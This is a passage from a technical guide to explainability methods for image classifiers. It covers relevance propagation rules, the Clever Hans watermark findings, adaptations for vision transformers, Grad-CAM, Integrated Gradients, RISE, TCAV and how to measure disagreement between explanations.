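The rule measures how far a pixel lies above its minimum when the weight is positive, and how far below its maximum when the weight is negative. A black pixel can therefore receive relevance if darkness there raises a neuron's output, whereas a comparison with a black picture would give it none. For inputs without fixed limits, the w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the input values.

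### A network with two inputs

A network with no biases has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Its hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3 and h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) = 3, and its output is their sum, 6. Each hidden unit supplies half the output, so each has a relevance of 3.

Under the basic rule, h₁ passes 2 back to x₁ and 1 back to x₂, the amounts it received from them. Unit h₂ received 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so it passes back 4 and −1. The totals are 2 + 4 = 6 for x₁ and 1 − 1 = 0 for x₂.

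If only positive contributions count in the lower layer, all of h₂'s relevance of 3 goes to x₁, and the totals become 5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. With the epsilon rule and ε = 1 in the lower layer, both denominators rise from 3 to 4. x₁ gets 3 × 2/4 + 3 × 4/4 = 4.5, and x₂ gets 3 × 1/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0. The rule absorbs the remaining 1.5.

| Rule in the lower layer | x₁ | x₂ | Total | Usual place in an image network |
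|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 0 | 6 | Last few layers |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | Fully connected layers near the output |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 5.43 | 0.57 | 6 | Convolutional layers |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | Convolutional layers |
| Pixel-layer, inputs between 0 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | First layer, for pixels |
| w² | 3.9 | 2.1 | 6 | First layer, for unbounded inputs |

The basic rule gives the same answer as multiplying each input by its gradient. A small increase in x₁ raises h₁ at a rate of 1 and h₂ at a rate of 2, so the gradient is 3, and multiplying by x₁ = 2 gives 6. A small increase in x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂ at the same rate, so the gradient is 0 and the product is also 0.

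In any ReLU network, the basic rule gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the gradient of the score with respect to that neuron. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. Suppose it is also true for every neuron k in some layer, so that Rₖ = aₖgₖ, where aₖ is the activation and gₖ is the gradient. For an active neuron, aₖ equals the sum in the denominator of the basic rule, so the two cancel and leave Rⱼ = aⱼ × Σₖ wⱼₖgₖ for each neuron j in the layer below. By the chain rule, that sum is the gradient for neuron j, so the relation holds at every layer below the output.

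The rules disagree about x₂ because its two effects cancel. Setting x₂ to zero leaves the output at 6, which supports the basic rule's answer of 0. But with x₁ at zero, x₂ produces an output of 1, so it supplies some evidence. Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) average these contributions of 0 and 1, giving 0.5 to x₂ and 5.5 to x₁. Both values fall between the basic and the positive-only answers.

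### Different rules at different depths

Practitioners usually combine several rules in one network. Samek and colleagues recommend the basic or epsilon rule near the output, where the remaining computation is fairly simple and the signs of contributions are still easy to interpret. For the convolutional layers below, they recommend gamma, or alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0, because many stacked layers make it hard to isolate the effect of a single pixel. Both rules favour positive contributions, which spreads relevance over groups of neighbouring pixels that act together. The pixel-layer rule then assigns relevance to the input pixels.

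*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) objects that this recipe requires users to tune the constants and mix the rules to suit each dataset. Samek and colleagues see the flexibility as an advantage when there is an objective measure of quality to tune against. Without one, a user may keep adjusting until the heatmap looks right. Montavon and colleagues even advise asking people which kind of explanation they understand best. It is safer to fix the rules before looking at the images under investigation and to report them with the results.

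Existing software can do most of this work. Holzinger and colleagues list Zennit and iNNvestigate, which both implement LRP in Python, and CoRelAy, which analyses large sets of heatmaps. The innsight package implements LRP in R and, like other implementations, allows a separate rule for each layer.

### Why the method suits convolutional networks

LRP takes little computation even for large networks. VGG-16, a convolutional network with 138 million weights, needs about 15.5 billion multiply-and-add operations to classify one picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Explaining the result by covering the pixels one at a time would take 50,176 extra runs, or about 780 trillion operations. LRP needs only one forward pass and roughly one backward pass. Samek and colleagues put its speed at hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics card, which makes it practical to explain every picture in a dataset.

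Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation can also be much less noisy than gradients. A ReLU network divides possible images into regions, and its score is a different linear function in each. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. The gradient jumps at every border between regions, so two almost identical images can have quite different gradients even though their scores are close, a problem called gradient shattering.

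The basic rule has the same noise because it equals gradient times input. Rules that limit or drop negative contributions produce cleaner heatmaps. Binder points out that under the alpha-beta rule no share can exceed (1 + β) times the relevance a neuron has to distribute, which is why +100 became +2 in the earlier example. But these rules also discard some of what the network computed, so a clean heatmap can be less faithful than a noisy one.

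Another attraction is signed relevance, which heatmaps often show in red and blue, but it is lost if every layer uses the positive-only rule. With other settings, the rule itself may partly determine the amount of negative relevance. Binder shows that under the alpha-beta rule, negative shares make up β/(1 + 2β) of the total size of the shares passed down by any neuron with both positive and negative inputs. With β = 1, that is always a third. A large blue area in such a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the network nearly chose another class.

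LRP produces a picture that people can lay over the photograph, and it also assigns relevance to every neuron between the output and the input. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) uses these intermediate scores to pick the neurons that matter most for a decision and builds a verbal explanation from them. It uses LRP partly because many other methods don't score individual neurons.

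### The horse classifier that relied on a source tag

The best-known discovery with LRP came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two models that recognised horses accurately. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises a picture's local features in a long list of numbers before classifying it.

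The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and that those of horses often had a copyright watermark. The test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs, so relying on the tags did not lower the Fisher vector classifier's test score.

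Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures to check what the heatmap suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are strong evidence that the tag affected the classifier's output, because they don't depend on LRP being correct.

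The neural network in this comparison barely used the tag, although people often retell the case as a story about deep learning. A different kind of neural network can pick it up, however. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a network to treat horses as anomalies among ordinary pictures, and its heatmaps highlighted the tags. Those heatmaps came from another explanation method, so the tag was a real feature of the data, not an artifact of LRP.

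Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar behaviour in a network that played a video pinball game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, and recordings of its games showed that it scored without them by nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over the same switch.

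### Clustering heatmaps to find shortcuts

Someone who looks at a few dozen heatmaps may miss a shortcut that affects one class or a small share of the pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort the heatmaps automatically:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which links each heatmap to those most like it and looks for sets with few links between them.
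4. Decide how many groups to inspect from the eigenvalues, a list of numbers that the clustering produces. A large jump between two neighbouring eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups.

An optional fifth step, t-SNE, plots each heatmap as a point on a plane, with similar heatmaps close together. A person then looks at examples from each group and judges whether the model's answers have a sound basis.

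SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognise horses. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag. The tag appeared in two groups because its position differs between upright and wide photographs. The clustering compares patterns by location, so it would probably have more trouble with a shortcut that can appear anywhere in a picture.

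SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, continuing the sky, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. The team had missed this when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding method strongly changed the network's output, which again confirmed the finding without relying on the heatmaps.

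SpRAy groups heatmaps rather than photographs because similar photographs can get the same label for different reasons. A person still has to make the final judgement. A hurdle is useful evidence for a horse in this dataset, but a model that relies on hurdles will do badly on horses in a field. SpRAy also can't find a shortcut that LRP fails to highlight.

Relevance scores can also help during training. Binder describes a method for classifiers that must learn a new class from very few examples. The method multiplies each internal feature by one plus its relevance, so training emphasises features with positive relevance. With five example photographs of each bird species, one model's accuracy rose from 63.1% to 66.6%. Most other comparisons also showed gains, though some were tiny, and a few showed slight losses. A comparison with random reweighting would show how much of the gain comes from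 the relevance scores.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules can look like a collection of tricks. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) offers a common justification based on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is measured at x̃. If f(x̃) = 0, the terms in the sum account for the whole score, and each can serve as the relevance of one input. Such an x̃ is called a root point. For a deep network, a good root point for the whole score is hard to find, and the gradient there is noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the expansion to one neuron at a time.

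Hidden unit h₂ in the two-input network shows how this produces different rules. Its output is 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 at the point (2, 1), and every point on the line 2x₁ = x₂ brings it to zero:

- The origin, (0, 0), gives 2 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and −1 × 1 = −1 for x₂. These are the basic rule's shares.
- The point (0.5, 1), reached by lowering only the input with a positive weight, gives 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 0. These are the positive-only shares.
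- The nearest root, (0.8, 1.6), gives 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 and −1 × (−0.6) = 0.6. These are the w² shares.

All three pairs add up to 3. The root point is in effect a baseline chosen separately for each neuron, so LRP also depends on a choice of baseline, as Shapley values depend on their comparison group. Samek and colleagues argue that the theory helps with that choice. They think using the origin brings irrelevant factors into the explanation because it is far from the actual input, whereas the root points of the epsilon and gamma rules lie closer. The alpha-beta rule fits the theory only when α = 1 and β = 0, so the setting that produces "nice-looking" heatmaps cannot be derived from it.

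Extending the theory from one neuron to a deep network requires another assumption, that a hidden neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. This is exact at the output, where c = 1, but in layers closer to the input, cₖ depends on the other activations too. Samek and colleagues argue that this dependence passes through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activation, so cₖ is roughly constant near the given activations. Their argument makes the assumption plausible but doesn't bound the error.

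### Objections to the theory

Holzinger and colleagues called LRP trustworthy partly because of its theoretical basis. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, quote that statement and argue that the theory can't support it. Shapley's axioms allow only one formula, but deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result and leaves the choice of root points to the user.

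The main proof covers two ways the user can choose root points. If the root points stay fixed under small changes to a layer's input, the whole procedure reduces to the network's gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point. This is almost gradient times input, the noisy method that the theory was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, their rate of change enters the relevance of the layer below, so a user could pick root points that produce any explanation.

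Another objection is that the root points are often in the wrong place. For a ReLU network, a first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is the same. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region, and note that the usual rules do not constrain root points to stay inside it. They tested 1,000 random inputs on a small, untrained three-layer network. Under every rule, some root points had a different gradient from the input. With the gamma rule and γ = 1, only 38.7% had the same gradient.

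The small network is a counterexample to any general guarantee, but it can't show how large the errors are in a trained image classifier. These results don't affect the source-tag and padding discoveries, which rest on edited pictures, but they do remove one reason to believe an unchecked heatmap. Deep Taylor decomposition is better used for designing and comparing rules than for proving their results correct.

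### When the heatmap ignores the class

The positive-only rule has a more practical fault, which Sixt and two colleagues had described in 2020. At each layer, every lower neuron receives a weighted mixture of the relevance above it, with no negative weights. Repeating this mixing across layers makes different starting points produce similar results.

Suppose the two-input network had a second class whose score of 6 came from the same hidden units, with 5 from h₁ and 1 from h₂. The positive-only rule would then give 4.33 to x₁ and 1.67 to x₂, compared with 5 and 1 for the first class. The two classes differ by 2 in the relevance of each hidden unit but by only 0.67 in the relevance of each input. Three more layers with the same mixing would reduce the difference to about 0.02. In a deep network, the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" can therefore be almost identical, and even replacing the last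 layer's weights with random numbers may not change them.

CLEVR-XAI had found that this rule highlighted the correct objects particularly well, and a 2022 version of the paper suggested that the problem might dominate only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the CLEVR-XAI experiment with a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes, and compared 1,000 heatmaps for right and wrong answers. The heatmaps barely changed when they explained a wrong answer instead of the right one, but changed much more when the question changed.

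Sixt and Landgraf trace this to the design of the network, which combines the question with every pair of picture locations before the final layers. By then, the question had already affected which locations were strongly active, so the heatmap could closely match the correct object without depending on the final layers or reflecting the answer.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues combined two rules, using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional ones, and found that their heatmaps did change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this result but point out that the convolutional part still produces fixed patterns, which the layers above can only make stronger or weaker. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the class can affect the heatmap only at that coarse resolution, however sharp the details look. Because its heatmaps still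 change with the class, a combination of rules is a better default than the positive-only rule throughout, which Samek and colleagues suggest as a first try for an unfamiliar ReLU network.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that ordinary LRP heatmaps did not distinguish between classes. Contrastive LRP addresses this problem by comparing two heatmaps. In the version described in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), the user computes one heatmap for the chosen class, say "zebra", and another that starts with the same score spread evenly over all the other classes. Comparing them highlights what is specific to zebras. However, the 2018 paper reports that the explanations for similar classes still look similar. Before relying on a heatmap for "dog", a user can at least compute the one for "cat" with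 the same rules, which takes a fraction of a second, and check whether the two differ.

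## Choosing an image method for the architecture and the question

The LRP rules for convolutional networks assume that each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Vision transformers, now a common alternative for classifying images, violate that assumption in several places. Anyone explaining a vision transformer therefore has to change the rules or use another method.

A vision transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches divides a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the others, and the model computes the class scores from its final state.

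The tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with all the keys, and softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of all the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of each key. The weights in A depend on the image, so for a patch showing a dog's ear, most of the weight might fall on the snout in one photograph and on the collar in another.

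### Where the convolutional rules break

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, giving 2. Gradient times input, which matches the basic LRP rule in a ReLU network, assigns 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight and 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value. The total is 4, twice the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, prove that products of two activations do not always conserve relevance.

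Softmax causes a different problem because it produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. With 197 tokens, each weight would then be 1/197, and that part of the output cannot be attributed to any input.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. It turns 1 and 3 into −1 and 1, and turns 2 and 6 into the same values. Because scaling the inputs leaves the output almost unchanged, gradient times input adds up to almost zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the share of relevance that survives is ε / (ε + variance), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance survives.

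Transformers also rely heavily on skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The basic rule conserves relevance through this addition, but when the input and output nearly cancel, it again gives them huge shares of opposite sign.

### Repairing the rules for standard vision transformers

Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance of the two inputs to a product or a skip connection so that the total matches the relevance that arrived from the layer above. In the 0.5 × 4 example, the weight and the value then get 1 each. Their method then multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class, drops negative results and combines the layers by matrix multiplication. The class token's row of the final matrix has one score for each of the 196 patches, and the software enlarges this grid of scores to the size of the photograph.

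They tested the method with ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, on the 50,000 validation pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They erased pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. With ordinary LRP, the area was 41.9 when the most relevant pixels were erased first and 43.5 when the least relevant were erased first, so the ranking carried hardly any information. With the new method, the areas were 17.0 and 54.2. On 4,276 pictures with outlined objects, the overlap between map and object, as a share of their combined area, rose from 32.9% to 62.0%.

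Attention rollout, a simpler method that multiplies the attention weights across layers, came much closer, with areas of 20.1 and 53.1. But it produces the same map for every class, so it can't separate the evidence for "dog" from the evidence for "cat". The method of Chefer and colleagues produces class-specific maps but ignores evidence against the class. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) also object in *AttnLRP* that the method's scores approximate an average of squared relevance and therefore no longer represent shares of the class score.

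Ali and colleagues proposed a simpler fix. After the network has classified the picture, they treat the attention weights and the layer normalisation divisors as constants. This makes both operations linear, so the basic rule applies. In code, this means blocking the gradient at those points and computing gradient times input. The explanation covers the content that attention moved between tokens, but not how the network computed the attention weights.

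Their experiments used text and graphs and did not include a standard vision transformer. They added the most relevant words to an empty film review and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. This area rose from 0.847 to 0.908, and fixing the normalisation alone raised it to 0.907. On handwritten digits cut into small regions and represented as graphs, the area rose only from 0.942 to 0.948.

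AttnLRP restores the missing path by passing relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. For inputs xᵢ and softmax outputs sᵢ with relevance Rᵢ, its rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Softmax turns inputs of 2 and 0 into outputs of about 0.88 and 0.12. If only the first output has relevance, say 1, the first input gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets nothing. The rule assigns the other 0.76 to a hidden constant, because softmax produces some output whatever its inputs. When two activations are multiplied, each gets half the relevance, which is also its Shapley value with a baseline of zero. Relevance passes unchanged through the division in layer normalisation.

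Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on ViT-B-16, the version of ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, using ImageNet. Their score is the area between the curves for erasing the least and the most relevant patches first, so higher is better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 |
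| Fixed attention weights, epsilon rule | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| Fixed attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 |

For this image model, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the linear layers, an older remedy for noise, added 3.53 points. The new treatment of attention, which passes relevance through the softmax, added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues say that accurate results still depend on tuning γ, an old difficulty.

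The extra 0.13 may also come with a loss of relevance. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that AttnLRP kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights stayed fixed. Someone who wants to read the heatmap as shares of the class score therefore has a reason to prefer fixed weights. Either choice is fairly simple to implement. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP amounts to gradient times input with a few altered layers, and LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* documents a library for running it on vision transformers.

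### Positions and newer designs

All these versions ignore the numbers that encode each patch's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) treats them as inputs too. If a content value of 3 and a position value of 1 add up to 4, and that sum has a relevance of 8, the content gets 6 and the position gets 2. The method then adds the positive relevance of both to produce one score per patch.

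They tested three sizes of DeiT, another vision transformer, on ImageNet. When they erased the least relevant pixels first, their method's area under the accuracy curve was on average 3.97 points higher than AttnLRP's (higher is better). When they erased the most relevant first, their method did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. Overlap with the outlined object rose from 50.1% to 51.4% on the largest model and from 52.9% to 55.9% on the smallest. Positions seem to help the map cover more of the object, but the evidence that they help find the most decisive patches is mixed.

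Many newer transformers do not keep a fixed grid of patches. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, while EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear version that needs less compute. Nishankar and colleagues ran AttnLRP on five such networks without adding rules for these operations. The total relevance fell to zero on four of them and grew to 3.08 times the class score on Swin, yet the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object in 80% to 98% of pictures. A user who looks only at the heatmap would miss this failure, but comparing the total relevance with the class score can reveal it.

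HiLRP sorts the network's operations into four types: linear maps, products of activations, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. Each type has one rule, so a new architecture needs a new rule only if it contains an operation outside these types. Merging four patches, for example, is a rearrangement followed by a linear map.

HiLRP avoids the collapse, but its pixel relevance adds up to only 0.13 to 0.77 of the class score on those five networks. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation for tokens, not for pixels. They also report how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object, using 100 pictures for each combination of method and network. Averaged over the eight transformers in their results, HiLRP scores 0.91, AttnLRP 0.88, Grad-CAM 0.87 and LIME 0.86. HiLRP's scores range from 0.70 to 0.98 and LIME's from 0.80 to 0.90, although they say HiLRP has the smallest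 spread.

These differences are small for a sample of 100 pictures, and the objects are so large and central that a fixed blob in the middle also scores very well. The better argument for HiLRP is that its relevance doesn't vanish or multiply on networks for which AttnLRP has no complete rules.

Other researchers are still working on both the maps and the software. *DAVE* (2026) calls stable, high-resolution explanations for vision transformers an open challenge. Its method starts from the gradient and tries to remove patterns that the patches and attention cause. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), it also holds the attention weights and normalisation fixed. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of individual operations that software records to compute gradients, which could reduce the need to write code for each architecture.

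### Grad-CAM gives a coarse map for one class

Someone who only needs to know whether a network used the dog or the background may not need LRP at all. Grad-CAM works on one layer, usually the last convolutional one. That layer produces many small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient and adds them up:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f_c/∂Aₖ(i, j)

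map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Here f_c is the score for class c, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells. Suppose one map has a weight of 0.5 and the values 4 and 0 in two cells, and another has a weight of −0.2 and the values 1 and 3. The first cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The second gets −0.6, which the method sets to 0, so evidence against the class disappears.

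A typical ResNet halves the width of a 224-pixel picture five times, which leaves a map of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM software enlarges the map smoothly, so it can look more detailed than it is. Grad-CAM can point to a dog's head, but it can't separate an eye from an ear in the same cell. A user can choose an earlier layer with a finer grid, though its patterns usually have less to do with the class.

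This is often enough for large, central objects. In tests by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the object in 98% of images for ResNet-50 and 100% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. They report no LRP scores for either network, so their results can't show which method is better on convolutional networks.

Results for transformers vary more. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM scored 0.93 in their pointing test but only 0.27 in the erasure test by Achtibat and colleagues, who applied it to the last attention map. The gap may be partly due to different adaptations of Grad-CAM. The pointing test also requires only one correct pixel, while the erasure score depends on the whole ranking. On one version of EfficientViT, Grad-CAM scored only 0.55 in the pointing test. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the model's linear attention, which leaves no suitable final feature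 map.

### Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline

Integrated Gradients addresses the saturation problem of plain gradients. It averages the gradient along a path from a baseline x′ to the image x, usually a straight line:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In a model with one input, x, the output might rise one-for-one with x until x = 1 and then stay constant. The gradient at x = 2 is 0. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

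In practice, a program approximates the integral by computing gradients at tens or hundreds of blended images. The attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the user can check whether the program used enough images. The method works on any network with usable gradients and needs no special rules for attention. It also gives the same explanation for two networks that compute the same function. LRP doesn't guarantee this because its rules depend on how the layers are built.

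The main difficulty is choosing the baseline, since a black baseline assigns no relevance to black pixels. Sarpong and Commey also list alternatives to the straight path, including paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image, so the user has to report both the baseline and the path.

Integrated Gradients maps can also remain noisy. Nishankar and colleagues compared explanations with sampled Shapley values for image regions. On three transformers, the rank correlation with these values was 0.19 to 0.28 for Integrated Gradients and 0.42 to 0.53 for HiLRP. Given these correlations and its low erasure score on ViT-B-16, Integrated Gradients is a weak first choice for transformers when suitable LRP rules exist.

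### RISE needs only the model's outputs

When a classifier returns only a score, RISE can explain it by covering random parts of the photograph and recording what happens. It makes small random grids of visible and hidden cells, enlarges them into smooth masks, and runs the model on each masked picture. A pixel's importance is the average score of the masked pictures, weighted by how visible that pixel was:

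importance(u) = [1 / (N × p)] × Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(u)

N is the number of masks, p is the average visibility, Mᵢ(u) is the visibility of pixel u under mask i, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Suppose four masks with p = 0.5 produce scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A pixel visible only under the first two masks gets (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8, while one visible only under the last two gets 0.15.

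RISE usually needs thousands of masks, and 4,000 runs of VGG-16 take about 62 trillion multiply-and-add operations. RISE also blacks out the hidden parts of the image, which can distort predictions just as other black patches can. Because the masks are random, small differences between regions may disappear in a second run.

LIME needs the same access and may be a better starting point. In the pointing tests by Nishankar and colleagues, LIME beat RISE on eight of ten networks, tied on one and lost on one. On ViT-Base, LIME scored 0.87 and RISE 0.73. LIME works with connected regions of similar pixels, which may follow an object's outline better than random blobs. But these tests again measure location, and the user still has to choose a fill colour and a kernel width for LIME.

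### Methods that describe what mattered

Heatmaps show only location, whereas TCAV tests a concept, such as whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The weights of the small classifier that recognises stripes give a direction v in the network's activations. For each zebra picture, TCAV computes

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a holds the activations in the chosen layer and h turns them into the zebra score. A positive result means that a small step towards "stripes" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive result, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. The user repeats the test with random pictures in place of the striped ones, because any direction can produce a high score by chance.

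Been Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV in 2018, tested it on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. They trained several networks, varying how often the captions were correct, then removed the captions to see how much each network depended on them. TCAV's scores broadly matched the results of this test. When 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. This is good evidence that location alone can mislead readers, although captions are easier to separate from a picture than features that are part of the object, such as a dog's fur.

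TCAV can only test concepts that someone has collected examples for. Its scores also describe a class as a whole, so a score of 0.8 for zebras doesn't explain how the model classified a particular photograph.

Concept relevance propagation starts from the network's own neurons instead. It runs LRP down to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one neuron or feature map, sets the rest to zero, and continues to the pixels. This gives a separate heatmap for each internal feature. To find out what a feature represents, the user looks at the pictures in which it received the most relevance.

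In the earlier network with two inputs, the basic rule gave x₂ a relevance of 0. x₂ gets +1 if we keep only hidden unit h₁, and −1 if we keep only h₂. An ordinary heatmap would leave x₂ blank, while separate heatmaps for h₁ and h₂ show that it supported one internal feature and opposed another.

Achtibat and colleagues later used relevance to find important neurons in Phi-1.5, a language model. The model completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons responded most strongly to texts about cold. When the researchers switched that neuron off and amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. The change shows that these neurons affected the answer, but the amplification was strong. Results from a few selected neurons in a text model also don't show how often the approach works on images. Neurons may also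 respond to several unrelated things, which makes a single label unreliable.

### Matching the method to the photograph

The network's architecture and the user's access to it usually rule out several methods before the question is considered. For a convolutional network, I'd start with Grad-CAM if the question is whether the dog or the background mattered, and with LRP if a small detail such as a watermark could be responsible. For a transformer, LRP with the gamma rule is a better default if every operation in the network has a propagation rule and the user checks the total relevance.

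Running a second method is useful, but its results may well differ from those of the first. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is expected because the methods answer different questions.

| Method | Access needed | Resolution | Model runs | Choices the user must make | Question answered |
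|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, convolutional network | Weights and activations | Pixels | One forward, about one backward | Rules and constants for each layer | Which pixels supplied the score, and which counted against it? |
| LRP, vision transformer | The same, plus rules for every operation | Patches or pixels | One forward, about one backward | γ; whether to hold attention weights fixed | Which parts supplied the score after attention mixed them? |
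| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of one layer | Often 7 by 7 cells | One forward, part of one backward | Layer | Roughly which region favoured this class? |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Pixels | Tens to hundreds, forward and backward | Baseline, path, number of steps | Which pixels account for the difference from the baseline? |
| RISE | Outputs only | Smooth regions | Thousands, forward only | Size, number and visibility of masks | Which regions go with a high score when visible? |
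| LIME | Outputs only | Connected regions | Hundreds to thousands, forward only | Regions, fill colour, kernel width | Which regions raise the score in a simple local formula? |
| TCAV | Activations and gradients of one layer | None; one number per concept | One forward and part of one backward per class picture, plus runs on the examples | Concept, examples, layer | Does this class depend on a concept I can name? |
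| Concept relevance propagation | Weights and activations | Pixels, one map per feature | One forward, about one backward per feature, plus a search for examples | LRP rules, layer, features | Which internal feature mattered, and where in the picture? |

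## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The quickest way to check an explanation is to run a second method on the same prediction. Other tests delete the features the explanation ranks highest, scramble the model's weights, or use an artificial model whose workings the tester knows. These tests take more effort, and an explanation can pass one and fail another.

### Comparing two explanations of one prediction

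Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who regularly work with explanations. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. All but one thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. The data scientists instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

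The team turned these habits into measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both lists contain.
- Rank agreement is the share that both lists have in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that both lists contain with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

Two more measures compare how two explanations order any features the user selects. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The other is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations.

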